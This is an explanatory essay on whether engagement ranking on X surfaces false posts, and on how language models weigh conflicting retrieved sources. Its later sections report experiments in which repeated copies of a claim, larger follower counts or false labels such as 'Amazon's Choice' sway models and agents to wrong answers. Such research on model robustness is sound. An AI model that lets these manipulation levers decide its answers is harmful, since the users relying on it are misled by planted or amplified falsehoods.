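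The same ratio raises the share of false posts by more when falsehoods are already common. In the first hour after an explosion, half of the matching posts might be wrong, and a ratio of 3 would then raise that share to 75 per cent.

A test of whether engagement ranking favors false claims has to include the posts that did not become popular. If a fact-checker finds that a quarter of the most popular posts about an event are false, that alone isn't evidence against the ranking, because a quarter of all the posts about the event may be false.

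Herding pushes the ratio towards 1 because it mostly adds chance, since an early vote can lift a true post as easily as a false one. Bought likes push the ratio above 1 only if people promoting false claims buy more likes, or use them more effectively, than people promoting true ones. That seems likely for political propaganda but less likely for a restaurant buying likes for photos of its actual food. Anger could push the ratio either way, because people get angry about real events as well as false claims.

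### Why the extreme top matters

A small difference in engagement between true and false posts can become larger when a search keeps only the most popular ones. Suppose that engagement scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that false posts score on average 0.1 standard deviations higher than true ones. A false post is then 1.08 times as likely as a true one to score above the true posts' average. But if the search keeps only posts more than 3 standard deviations above that average, it keeps about 0.19 per cent of false posts and about 0.13 per cent of true ones, a ratio of roughly 1.4. If 10 per cent of the matching posts are false, about 13 per cent of the posts it keeps would be false.

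If the cut kept 2 per cent of true posts, false posts would be about 1.27 times as likely as true ones to pass it. Grok would read about that proportion of posts if it takes 10 of X's 500 candidates. The size of the initial difference between the averages matters far more than the exact cut. With a difference of 0.5 standard deviations instead of 0.1, false posts would be 4.6 times as likely to pass the cut at 3 standard deviations. If true posts have the higher average, the same effect favours them instead.

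The result depends on the bell curve, but engagement is usually far more lopsided, with a few posts getting an enormous share. Ciampaglia and colleagues note that the popularity of memes follows a power law. Suppose the number of posts with more than x likes is proportional to 1/x, and a false post gets 10 per cent more likes than it would if it were true. False posts are then 1.1 times as likely as true ones to pass any cut, however high, so raising the cut does not increase their advantage. X has not published how its scores are distributed, so it is unclear which case is closer to its search.

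### What engagement ranking does to feeds

Researchers have compared engagement-ranked feeds on X with chronological ones. These comparisons give some idea of what ranking by engagement selects, though they cover feeds rather than search results.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user about each one. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents than the latest tweets did.

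Users showed little preference for the algorithm's tweets, rating them only slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) and rating the political ones lower (by 0.18). When the researchers re-ranked each user's tweets, about twenty in all, by whether the user wanted to see more like them, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. A chatbot that searched for what people say they want to read might therefore get posts that were more pleasant but also more one-sided.

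Twitter's algorithm could add tweets from accounts that a user did not follow, so some of the difference may come from those accounts rather than from the order of the tweets. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by examining which posts X promoted from followed accounts only. Those accounts' posts generally fitted the user's values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but X tended to promote the ones that fitted less well, with a correlation of −0.15. This tendency was much stronger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

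Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts in both the algorithmic and the chronological feeds of several hundred American users in 2023. The difference most relevant to a chatbot is that news outlets wrote only 11.3 per cent of the posts in the algorithmic feeds, compared with 26.7 per cent in the chronological ones. Political activists had a larger share of the algorithmic feeds than of the chronological ones (27.3 per cent compared with 21.5), as did entertainment accounts (51.6 per cent compared with 42.4). Posts in the algorithmic feeds had a median of 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feeds.

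A chatbot whose search ranked posts the same way would retrieve fewer posts from people whose job includes checking whether the explosion happened. But engagement may not explain the whole drop. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts that users do not follow, which reduces the share from any type of account they follow heavily, and X may have had other reasons to rank news outlets lower. News outlets also make mistakes, and an activist who lives across the street may have the facts first. None of these audits checked whether the posts were true, so they do not show whether the likelihood ratio was above or below 1.

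## Whether false claims get more engagement than true ones

The belief that lies travel faster than truth owes much to one study of Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced rumours on the site from its launch in 2006 to 2017. Their basic unit was the cascade, an original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. They collected about 126,000 cascades, but these covered only about 2,400 different stories, according to Science News, because many people can tweet the same story separately.

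The researchers judged the stories using verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, which agreed in 95 to 98 per cent of cases. The top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. After adjusting for the original tweeter's follower count, activity and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that a false story was 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than a true one.

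Large accounts and bots did not explain the difference. People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average than people who spread true ones, and the results held when the researchers removed accounts that appeared to be automated.

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was part of the reason. For about 5,000 users who had spread rumours, they compared the topics of each rumour with those of a sample of tweets the user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did, and replies to them contained more words expressing surprise and disgust. The researchers did not claim that novelty caused the retweets. If it did, false posts about a single explosion may have less of an advantage over true ones, because a real explosion is surprising too, though a denial that anything exploded is not very novel. The gap between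 true and false stories was in fact wider for politics than for terrorism or natural disasters.

A less-discussed result from the same paper is that a larger fraction of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades. Each cascade starts with its own tweet, so a big true story may appear in a search as many posts with a few retweets each, and a false one as a handful of posts with thousands. Sorting by engagement would put the false story's posts first, whereas sorting by time would mostly show the true story's posts.

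### Which stories get fact-checked

Every story in the main sample was one that a fact-checking organisation had chosen to investigate. Fact-checkers don't investigate routine statements from a fire service, so the true stories were ones that somebody had found important or hard to believe. The researchers' search method also favoured tweets with many readers. They looked for replies that linked to a fact-checking site and traced the tweet that each reply answered, so a tweet entered the data only if a reader had posted such a link.

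This kind of selection can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose there are 1,000 true stories and 1,000 false ones, and 50 of each go viral. Fact-checkers examine 40 of the viral false stories, which seem urgent, and 60 of the other false ones. They see less need to confirm viral true stories, so they examine only 10 of those and 90 of the other true ones. In the checked sample, 40 per cent of the false stories and 10 per cent of the true ones went viral. The likelihood ratio appears to be 4, although its real value is 1. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if fact-checkers confirm true stories only once they are widely discussed.

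Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and built a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. An algorithm picked out rumours from 3 million English tweets, and three students investigated them separately, agreeing on 90 per cent. The results were nearly identical to those from the main sample, with false rumours spreading further and faster than true ones. This largely answers the concern about which rumours the organisations chose to check. But because the algorithm selected rumours, this sample probably also contained little ordinary true news.

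Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge in a note that an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found more shares per true rumour than per false one. They did not consider it definitive because it was small and predated the growth of false news after 2013.

### Cascades of equal size

The 2018 study reported that false stories spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than true ones. These four differences are related. For example, a cascade of 10,000 people has room for much longer chains of retweets than a cascade of ten, so a difference in size alone can produce a difference in depth.

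Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) by comparing true and false cascades from the same Twitter data that had reached the same number of people. Almost all of the structural differences disappeared. According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by the pattern of retweets. Overall, false cascades were still larger, apparently because each person who saw a false story was more likely to pass it on.

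A simple model shows how much a small difference of this kind can matter. Let R be the average number of new people who share a post because one person shared it. If R is below 1, the cascade eventually dies out, and its average size is

1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5, a cascade has two people on average, and raising R by 10 per cent increases the average to only 2.2. At R = 0.9, the average is ten people, and the same percentage increase raises it to 100. A slight preference for sharing false stories could therefore produce much higher repost counts, but only for posts that people were already sharing at a high rate.

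Engagement ranking depends on these counts and, as far as X has disclosed, not on the shape of the retweet chains, so the finding that held up is the one that matters for retrieval. That finding is still based on stories that fact-checkers selected, because Juul and Ugander reused the 2018 data.

### One user's posts compared with each other

In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) set out to collect every post that linked to a rated news site, so that they wouldn't depend on fact-checkers' choices. They gathered 10,966,502 posts from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, mostly from January 2024. They scored each post from 0 to 1 for the quality of the site it linked to. The scores came from existing ratings of 11,520 sites, which combined the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. Reuters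 and the BBC scored about 1, Fox News and the Daily Mail about 0.5, and Infowars about 0.

A direct comparison of Reuters links with Infowars links would also compare the people who share them, who may have very different numbers of followers. The researchers dealt with this by giving each user a separate baseline:

log(E + 1) = a + b · Q

Here E is the number of likes and reshares a post received, Q is the quality of the site it links to, and a is the baseline for the user who posted it. The slope b then depends only on whether posts that link to better sites do better or worse than the same user's other posts.

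On all seven platforms, engagement fell as the quality of the linked site rose. A given user's posts with links to the lowest-quality sites received roughly 7 per cent more engagement than their posts with links to the highest-quality ones. Political leaning had no consistent effect across platforms, as news did better on platforms where most of the news shared its leaning.

Ranking algorithms cannot be the whole cause, because the relationship was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Paywalls did not explain it either. An important contributor was low engagement with a few famous outlets, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters. The researchers found less evidence that low-quality sites did unusually well. People may scroll past a Reuters headline because they have already seen the news elsewhere, in which case part of the 7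 per cent has little to do with any appeal of falsehood.

On X, where the researchers could also count views, quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement. Posts with low-quality links drew more reactions but not correspondingly more views. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X may have limited the distribution of these posts, or that the people who repost such links have few followers.

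The study measured the quality of websites and did not check individual claims. Infowars can report a real explosion, and a user can attach a Reuters link to a false summary. The study also left out posts without news links. For the explosion query, that would exclude most of the important posts, such as the clip, the neighbour's account and the fire service's denial.

High-quality news was also far more common and got much more engagement in total, so a search for the most popular news links would return mostly reliable sites, even with a 7 per cent advantage for the worst ones.

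### Differences between accounts

Giving each user a baseline makes the comparison fairer, but there is no reason for a search engine to do the same. When X ranks posts about the explosion, a post from a commentator with a million followers competes with one from a neighbour who has 40. False posts' advantage in search will be greater than 7 per cent if the accounts that share falsehoods have larger audiences than the accounts that correct them, but it could disappear if news agencies and fire services have the larger audiences.

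Comparisons between accounts have produced some much larger figures. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covered six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. It reported a "misinformation premium", the factor by which low-credibility accounts get more interactions per follower than high-credibility ones. The premium was about 10 on X, up from about 4 in the first measurement, and about 11 on YouTube.

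These figures are rates per follower, so they do not mean that a low-credibility post gets ten times as many likes. For example, an account with 5,000 followers and 50 interactions per post would have ten times the rate of a newspaper with 500,000 followers and 500 interactions per post, but a ranking by likes would still put the newspaper first. The premium is better evidence about how platforms and audiences treat different accounts. LinkedIn had no premium, which Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* attributes to choices about product design and policy.

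The type of engagement also matters. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, found that high-credibility content drew more engagement in total. Among tweets with equal total engagement, however, low-credibility ones had more retweets, fewer replies and about as many likes. A ranking that counted only retweets would therefore favour low-credibility tweets over high-credibility ones with the same total, while one that gave extra weight to replies would favour the high-credibility tweets. X's published formula for Top weights retweets and replies equally, so the difference should mostly cancel out there.

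### Where misleading posts did worse

The 2018 result was reversed when ordinary users chose what to check. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) used data from Birdwatch, a pilot programme that Twitter later renamed Community Notes. Its volunteers could pick any tweet, mark it as misleading or not, and write a note explaining why. The researchers matched 15,256 tweets checked between January 2021 and February 2022 with their retweet counts.

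Misleading tweets had 1,478 retweets on average, compared with 2,478 for the others. After adjusting for followers, sentiment and other characteristics, Drolsbach and Pröllochs estimated that misleading tweets received about 37 per cent fewer retweets. The notes are very unlikely to have caused this difference. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that visible notes slow the spread of false posts, but almost nobody outside the pilot could see them at the time.

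The volunteers had chosen very different tweets from the ones in the 2018 study. The accounts that posted the tweets they chose had about 40 times as many followers on average, and 49 per cent were verified, compared with 2 per cent in the earlier data. The volunteers marked only 872 of the tweets, or about 6 per cent, as not misleading. People have less reason to write a note on a true tweet than on a false one, unless the true tweet is prominent and others are disputing it, so the true tweets in this sample were probably much more viral than true tweets in general.

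Tweeters' follower counts explain only part of the result, because the estimate already adjusts for them. Drolsbach and Pröllochs conclude that the choice of posts strongly affects whether true or false claims seem to get more engagement, and they do not argue that volunteers select a more representative sample than professionals. The labels are also less reliable than professional verdicts. Each came from the first volunteer to write a note about a tweet, and when seven outsiders reviewed 300 of the notes, their typical rating agreed at least somewhat with only 73 per cent of them.

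Some kinds of misleading tweet got more retweets than accurate ones. Volunteers could tick several reasons for calling a tweet misleading, and the model estimated a separate effect for each. Its coefficients imply about 59 per cent more retweets for manipulated media, 51 per cent more for satire and 22 per cent fewer for factual errors. On these estimates, a tweet with both manipulated media and a factual error would still get about 23 per cent more retweets than an accurate one. A doctored picture of a fireball may therefore get more retweets than a false sentence about it.

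### AI-generated posts

Since 2022 generative AI has made fake pictures and videos much easier to produce. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), by Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, examined 82,076 posts on X from a two-year period, each with a Community Note that other users had rated helpful. The researchers used a language model to identify, from the notes, 6,024 posts (about 7 per cent) that contained AI-generated content.

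AI-generated misleading posts had 16 per cent more reposts, 19 per cent more likes and 12 per cent more views than other misleading posts, after adjustments for topic, type of media and the author's account. Before adjustment, the gap in likes was 48 per cent, so part of the AI-generated posts' popularity came from these other factors. Among all the misleading posts, those with videos had 46 per cent more reposts than those without media.

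The researchers also had a language model rate how believable each post was. Posts rated medium or high received fewer likes than posts rated low, but they also received fewer views, which may explain some of the difference. AI-generated posts were less believable on average than other misleading posts and almost twice as likely to be about entertainment, so many of the likes may have been for a joke or an impressive picture.

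A chatbot that reads only the text, as Grok does by default with videos, could easily misread such a post. Viewers may see that the burning tower is artificial, but the caption reads like a news report.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, compared AI-generated content with two older forms of visual misinformation, edited media and real media with a misleading caption. Their data paired more than 150,000 Community Notes with the posts they concerned. The researchers added up each post's reposts, likes and replies and called a post viral if it was in the top 1 per cent for its month and type of media. They then calculated a "Virality Share" for each category c:

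V = P(c | viral) / P(c)

This is the category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts. A value above 1 means the category is over-represented among viral posts.

| Category | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Because 1 per cent of posts counted as viral, the first figure means that about 1.6 per cent of AI-generated images went viral. Much of the attention these images got was in likes, while miscaptioned posts got relatively more reposts and replies.

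Miscaptioned clips, such as old footage of a fireball presented as new, made up 76 per cent of the videos and were by far the largest category. They were slightly under-represented among viral posts, by a factor of 0.97, which suggests that about 73 per cent of the viral misleading videos were miscaptioned. A chatbot is therefore more likely to encounter an old clip than an AI-generated one, although each AI-generated video is more likely to go viral.

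Virality Share resembles the likelihood ratio but compares a category with the average for all posts. In the earlier example with a likelihood ratio of 3, the false posts had a Virality Share of 2.5 (25 per cent divided by 10 per cent). Neither AI study can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for truth, because both collected only posts that somebody had flagged as misleading.

### What the estimates would mean for a search

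The table converts the engagement advantage of false posts into a share of search results. It assumes that 10 per cent of the posts matching a query are false and that engagement follows the power law described earlier, in which 10 per cent more likes makes a post 1.1 times as likely to pass any cut. It also treats the 70 per cent higher chance of a retweet as 70 per cent more engagement, and low-quality links as false posts.

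| Source of the estimate | Engagement of false posts relative to true ones | False share of top posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mosleh and colleagues | 1.07 | 10.6% |
| Vosoughi and colleagues | 1.70 | 15.9% |
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | 0.63 | 6.6% |

Only the 2018 estimate would make the results much worse, but it is the oldest and concerns rumours more than ordinary news. The 7 per cent figure comes from the most complete sample, but it would add less than one false post per hundred the chatbot reads. If engagement were distributed differently, the same advantages could have larger effects among the very highest-ranked posts.

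All three estimates combine posts about many subjects, whereas a chatbot's query selects posts about one. The closest evidence on true and false posts about the same subject comes from *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, which covered the 2017 French presidential election. It found 4,888 shares of links to fake stories and 1,275 shares of articles debunking them in a collection of 60 million tweets. Fake stories averaged 27.3 shares each, and debunking articles averaged 7.12. A fake story and the article debunking it would often match the same query, because the article usually names the claim it rejects.

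That is nearly a fourfold difference, but the authors warn that they may have missed debunks by newspapers other than Le Monde. The figures also count shares per story, so they don't show how much engagement any single post received. Debunks are only one kind of true post. In the first hour after an explosion, before anyone has written one, the true posts come mostly from witnesses and officials.

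No published study seems to have compared the share of false posts among the ten with the most engagement to the share among all posts that match the same query, including those with no likes. Researchers would need to choose a set of events, collect all the posts that match a typical query, and have people judge whether each post is true without seeing its engagement counts.

Researchers would also have to save the posts as the event unfolded. Chrysidis and colleagues had to leave out posts that had been deleted or that came from accounts X had suspended, and a collection made weeks later would have the same gap. If the most viral falsehoods are the most likely to be deleted, such a collection would understate how much engagement false posts had when a chatbot might have read them.

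## How models choose between conflicting sources

A model can retrieve a viral falsehood without repeating it in its answer. If it retrieves ten posts about the fireball, some may report an explosion and others deny it. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when retrieved texts contradict each other or what the model learned in training. The model can then take one side, report both or answer that it can't tell. Training is little help with an event from an hour ago, so the answer has to depend on what the posts say, who wrote them and how many of them agree.

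In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how much a claim's source and the number of copies affect which claim a model favours. Earlier experiments had found that models tend to favour passages that are more relevant to the question, agree with the models' training or are repeated in other passages. According to the researchers, none had examined the effect of a claim's source.

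### A test with invented facts

The researchers used invented people, buildings, companies and events, so that no model could know the answers from training. They used 373 of these entities to make 7,440 pairs of descriptions that differed in a single detail. In one pair, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other gave it as 14 August 1987. The sources were also invented, and included the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, a person called Natalie Kennedy and a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505.

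The 13 models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. Each model read the two tables and a question, such as when Sarah Kim was born, and chose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, first with no sources in the prompt and then with a source above each table. Their preference score is the difference:

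SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55 per cent when neither table has a source. When the researchers attribute that date to the civil registry and the 1987 date to a social media user, the probability rises to 70 per cent. The score is the difference, 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the first probability removes from the score any tendency to pick 1986 whatever its source.

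Many models also favour the first table or the last, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two scores. If the probability rose by 15 points in the original order and by 12 points in the reverse order, from 40 to 52 per cent, the average would be 13.5 points.

Sarah Kim has no real birthday, so the score measures how far a source moves an answer, not whether the answer is right. The design still resembles breaking news in that the model has no earlier knowledge to check the claims against.

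### Institutions, individuals and follower counts

All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave more weight to a claim with a named source than to one marked as having no source. When both claims had sources, the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or drew less attention to the sources.

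The researchers also repeated the test with a third option, that the question can't be answered. This is arguably the right answer when two tables are equally plausible, but most models rarely chose it. With sources named, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12 per cent or less. The other four, all among the larger models, gave it between 40 and 56 per cent. Most of the models would therefore have picked a side about the explosion without enough evidence.

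The ranking puts social media users near the bottom, which is good news for anyone worried about viral posts. But popularity also had an effect. When both claims came from social media users, all the models tended to favour the account with more followers. The researchers compared accounts with 1 to 99 followers to accounts with 1,000 to 999,999, so the neighbour with 40 followers who saw what happened would be in the lower group. Higher-circulation newspapers had the same advantage over lower-circulation ones. The newspapers' advantage disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the models were not just choosing the source with the bigger number beside it.

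A follower count measures the size of an account's audience, not the engagement a particular post received. But large accounts have more people who can like and repost their posts. If the search results also show follower counts, a post from a large account could benefit both in the ranking and when the model chooses between claims.

Another experiment found a less consistent effect. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. In some tests they replaced the outlets' names with credentials, such as the number of followers on X. Some models preferred sources with more followers and others preferred sources with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini leaned towards fewer followers when the researchers asked it to compare the sources directly, but towards more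 when it had to choose between stories. The two experiments used different tasks, and the gap between 40 followers and 400,000 may matter more than the gap between two well-known outlets. This evidence does not establish a general rule that models trust large accounts.

Khan and colleagues also found that a reliable source can lose its advantage on social media because the model does not recognise its handle. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 per cent of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in 53 per cent, close to chance, when it saw only the X handle, @apfactcheck. A fire service with an abbreviated handle could have the same problem. The made-up handles in the birthday experiment all looked like those of individuals, so its results do not show whether models treat an official account on X as a government source or as an ordinary user.

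### Two copies of one claim

The models' order of preference among sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users and varied how many users made the claim and how many times the claim's table appeared. The numbers below are average changes in the preference score, in points, compared with one user whose table appears once.

| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
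|---|---|---|
| One user | 0 | 30.0 |
| Two users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

When two users made the same claim in two separate tables, all 13 models switched from the government source to the users' side. This is unlikely to have been a sensible response to two sources outnumbering one. The models stayed with the government source when the researchers named both users above a single table, although the majority was the same. They also switched when the researchers printed one user's table twice, even though only one user was disagreeing with one government office.

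In the table, a second copy of the claim adds about 30 points with one user and about 28 with two. A second user adds 6 points if the claim appears once and 4 if it appears twice. Most of the change therefore comes from repeating the text. The tendency to favour a claim because it appears more than once in the context is called repetition bias.

A calculation shows how far this departs from good reasoning. Suppose a government office is right 80 per cent of the time and a social media user 60 per cent, that they judge independently, and that the two dates they give start out equally likely. If one user contradicts the office, the user's date has a 27 per cent chance of being correct. If a second user independently agrees with the first, the chance rises to 36 per cent. If the first user's post is repeated instead, the chance should stay at 27 per cent. The reliabilities are invented, but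 a copied post would not justify a large change whatever their values.

Models also showed repetition bias when the repeated claim had no source. The bias was strongest when neither claim had a source, so naming the sources reduced it a little.

A search for the fireball clip could easily produce such repetition, because people copy captions and quote one another. Engagement ranking may add to it if several popular posts carry the same caption. The same weakness would help a campaign that publishes one claim in many places. But people often describe the same clip in different words, and the experiment used identical tables, so it did not test how much the effect shrinks when the wording changes.

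The models are also older and smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and they answered with a single letter, without reasoning step by step. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) provide some evidence in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* that the effect differs between models. They asked four models to act as social media users and read five feeds of four tweets each, with one statement appearing in every feed. Afterwards the models rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth and, in separate runs, for importance, interest and sentiment.

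Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were also among the 13 models in the birthday experiment, gave repeated statements higher truth ratings. The increase was larger for statements the models had rated low when new, whereas a defence against falsehoods would need it to be smaller. Qwen's ratings rose on the other scales too, so repetition seems to have made it more favourable to the statement in general. GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model of the four, showed no effect on its truth ratings and was mildly sceptical of repeated content. Rating a statement is a different task from choosing between two contradictory ones, so this does not prove that GPT-5-nano would favour the fire service over a repeated post that contradicts it.

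### Prompts and training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, an instruction to identify which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This moved the models back towards the government source, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to its original ranking. Khan and colleagues also prompted models to disregard their preferences for particular sources, largely without success.

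Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and made two copies of it. One copy, the teacher, stayed as it was and saw each pair of tables once. The other, the student, saw the same pair both with and without a repeated table, and training adjusted it to give the teacher's answers in both cases. It minimised

loss = 0.2 · D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher, student with repetition)

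where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose that the teacher gives the registry's date 70 per cent. If a second copy of the user's table pulls the student down to 40 per cent, the second term is large, and training pushes the student back towards 70. The first term discourages the student from changing its answers when nothing is repeated.

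The researchers trained the student on newspapers and individuals and tested it on government and social media sources, which it had not seen in training. They kept an instruction in the prompt to consider credibility. When a claim without a source appeared twice against a government source, repetition moved the score by 45.9 points before training and 9.6 points after, a reduction of 79.2 per cent. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government source. When the repeated claim came from a social media user instead, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

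Before training, the same model preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points when each claim appeared once, so very little repetition was enough to reverse the preference. Training and the new prompt raised the preference for government sources to 9.1 points.

A developer could also delete duplicates before the model reads them. The researchers acknowledge that this would have worked perfectly in their experiment, but it is harder with real documents, which are rarely identical. It can also destroy evidence. If two neighbours write "heard a huge bang" without having seen each other's posts, the second post is further evidence of a bang. Training may carry a similar risk, because it made the student treat two users who each had their own table more like two users who shared one. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on larger models or on ordinary prose.

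### Search agents and social media sites

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied newer models in conditions closer to real use. Several, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, date from 2026. The researchers gave 12 search agents 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each agent searched the live web, read the title, web address and a short extract for up to ten results, and chose which ones to show the user.

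To compare sources fairly, the researchers paired results that came from different sites but met the same requirements, such as a hotel's location and price. A separate language model had judged whether each result met the requirements, without seeing which site it came from. The researchers also rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. They then estimated how many percentage points more or less often each agent selected a site's results than those of an average site. The table gives the lowest and highest of these estimates among the 12 agents. A dash means the site was not among the 20 most frequent in that kind of search.

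| Site | Hotels | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −52 to −19 | −37 to −13 | – |
| Reddit | −51 to −24 | −37 to −13 | −38 to −21 |
| YouTube | −46 to −8 | −35 to −12 | −34 to −10 |
| Booking.com | +6 to +21 | – | – |

Every agent selected Facebook, Reddit and YouTube less often than an average site in every kind of search where the three were common. X was not among the most frequent sites, so we can't tell from the study how the agents would treat posts from it.

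The preference was strong enough to override quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a site the agent preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the typical agent chose the worse result 68 per cent of the time. It did so 2 per cent of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19 per cent when both sites were neutral.

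Some of this may be due to the text of the extracts, since a hotel's Facebook post can meet the same listed requirements as a booking page and still be less useful. The researchers therefore swapped the web addresses of two results without changing the text. In product searches, models were 19 to 65 points more likely to select an item when it had a preferred site's address than when it had an avoided site's. In hotel searches the difference was 3 to 24 points, and it was not statistically significant for three of the 12 models. The address matters, but it probably explains only part of the low scores for Facebook and Reddit in hotel searches.

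The researchers also showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with the name of a made-up shop. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80 per cent of the examples, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time between equally good products. When the figure was 20 per cent, they chose it 25 to 29 per cent of the time. A model could learn to distrust social media in the same way if the better answers in its training examples usually came from elsewhere.

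Models seem to rely on the source most when other information is missing. When the text gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a preferred shop was probably cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the web address was unrelated to the price had almost no effect. Posts about a fireball often omit when and where somebody filmed it, and a model might fill that gap with assumptions about the account.

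Choosing a hotel differs from judging a claim, though. An agent may avoid Facebook because a user can't easily book a room there, but still believe a Facebook post about a fire.

### Likes and views as evidence

The numbers shown beside sources so far have been follower counts or circulation figures. A search tool could also pass on each post's likes and views, which the model might treat as evidence that a claim is true. A direct test would be to show a model the same posts with different like counts and check whether the accuracy of its answers changes. This experiment does not appear to have been published, but several similar ones have.

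Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, simulated the Chinese platform Weibo with 558 users, all run by a small Qwen model. The users saw running totals of likes and reshares before deciding whether to like, repost or quote a post. Their sensitivity to the totals varied with circumstances such as how many posts they saw at once. But the totals grew from the simulated users' own choices, so a post with many likes may have had some other quality that the model favoured from the start. The experiment also measured engagement, and a model may like a post without treating it as true.

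*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) asked models whether claims in social media posts were true. Its example prompt includes an account with 12,000 followers, but its matched comparisons changed only the account holder's job, for instance from accountant to line cook, so they do not isolate the effect of follower count.

Tests of product recommendations go further in varying signs of popularity. In one example from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 correctly chose the best of several pans because of its construction, but switched to a worse pan when the researchers added false labels such as "Amazon's Choice" to the worse pan's description. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), several kinds of praise together raised the share of agents choosing a tool by 44 percentage points for one small GPT model and 43 for another, while a single kind had a smaller effect.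 In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), the strongest sales text for a skincare product mentions more than 2 million views, but it also includes poll results and a satisfaction rate, so the test could not isolate the effect of the views.

The closest evidence on factual questions comes from *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which tested models with false statements that most people favoured a wrong answer. Even DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, became much less accurate on questions about which response people prefer. Its written reasoning often began with an independent judgement and then moved towards the supposed majority. On factual questions, reasoning models were less affected than ordinary ones. A like count is a weaker hint than an explicit statement about what most people think, so its effect could well be smaller.

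If models treat likes as a sign of quality, they will often be misled. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied corrections that Weibo users attach to other people's posts. They found a correlation of only 0.068 between a correction's quality and the engagement it received, so a model that preferred the correction with more likes would do little better than one that picked at random.

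### When every source is a post

Models trust some sources more than others, so the third premise, that they repeat what they retrieve, is too simple. They mostly discount anonymous social media users, which can protect the person asking only if the context also contains a better source. When Grok answers from a keyword search of X, every source in the context is a post, and a general preference for newspapers over social media doesn't help it choose among them unless one comes from a newspaper's account and the model recognises that account.

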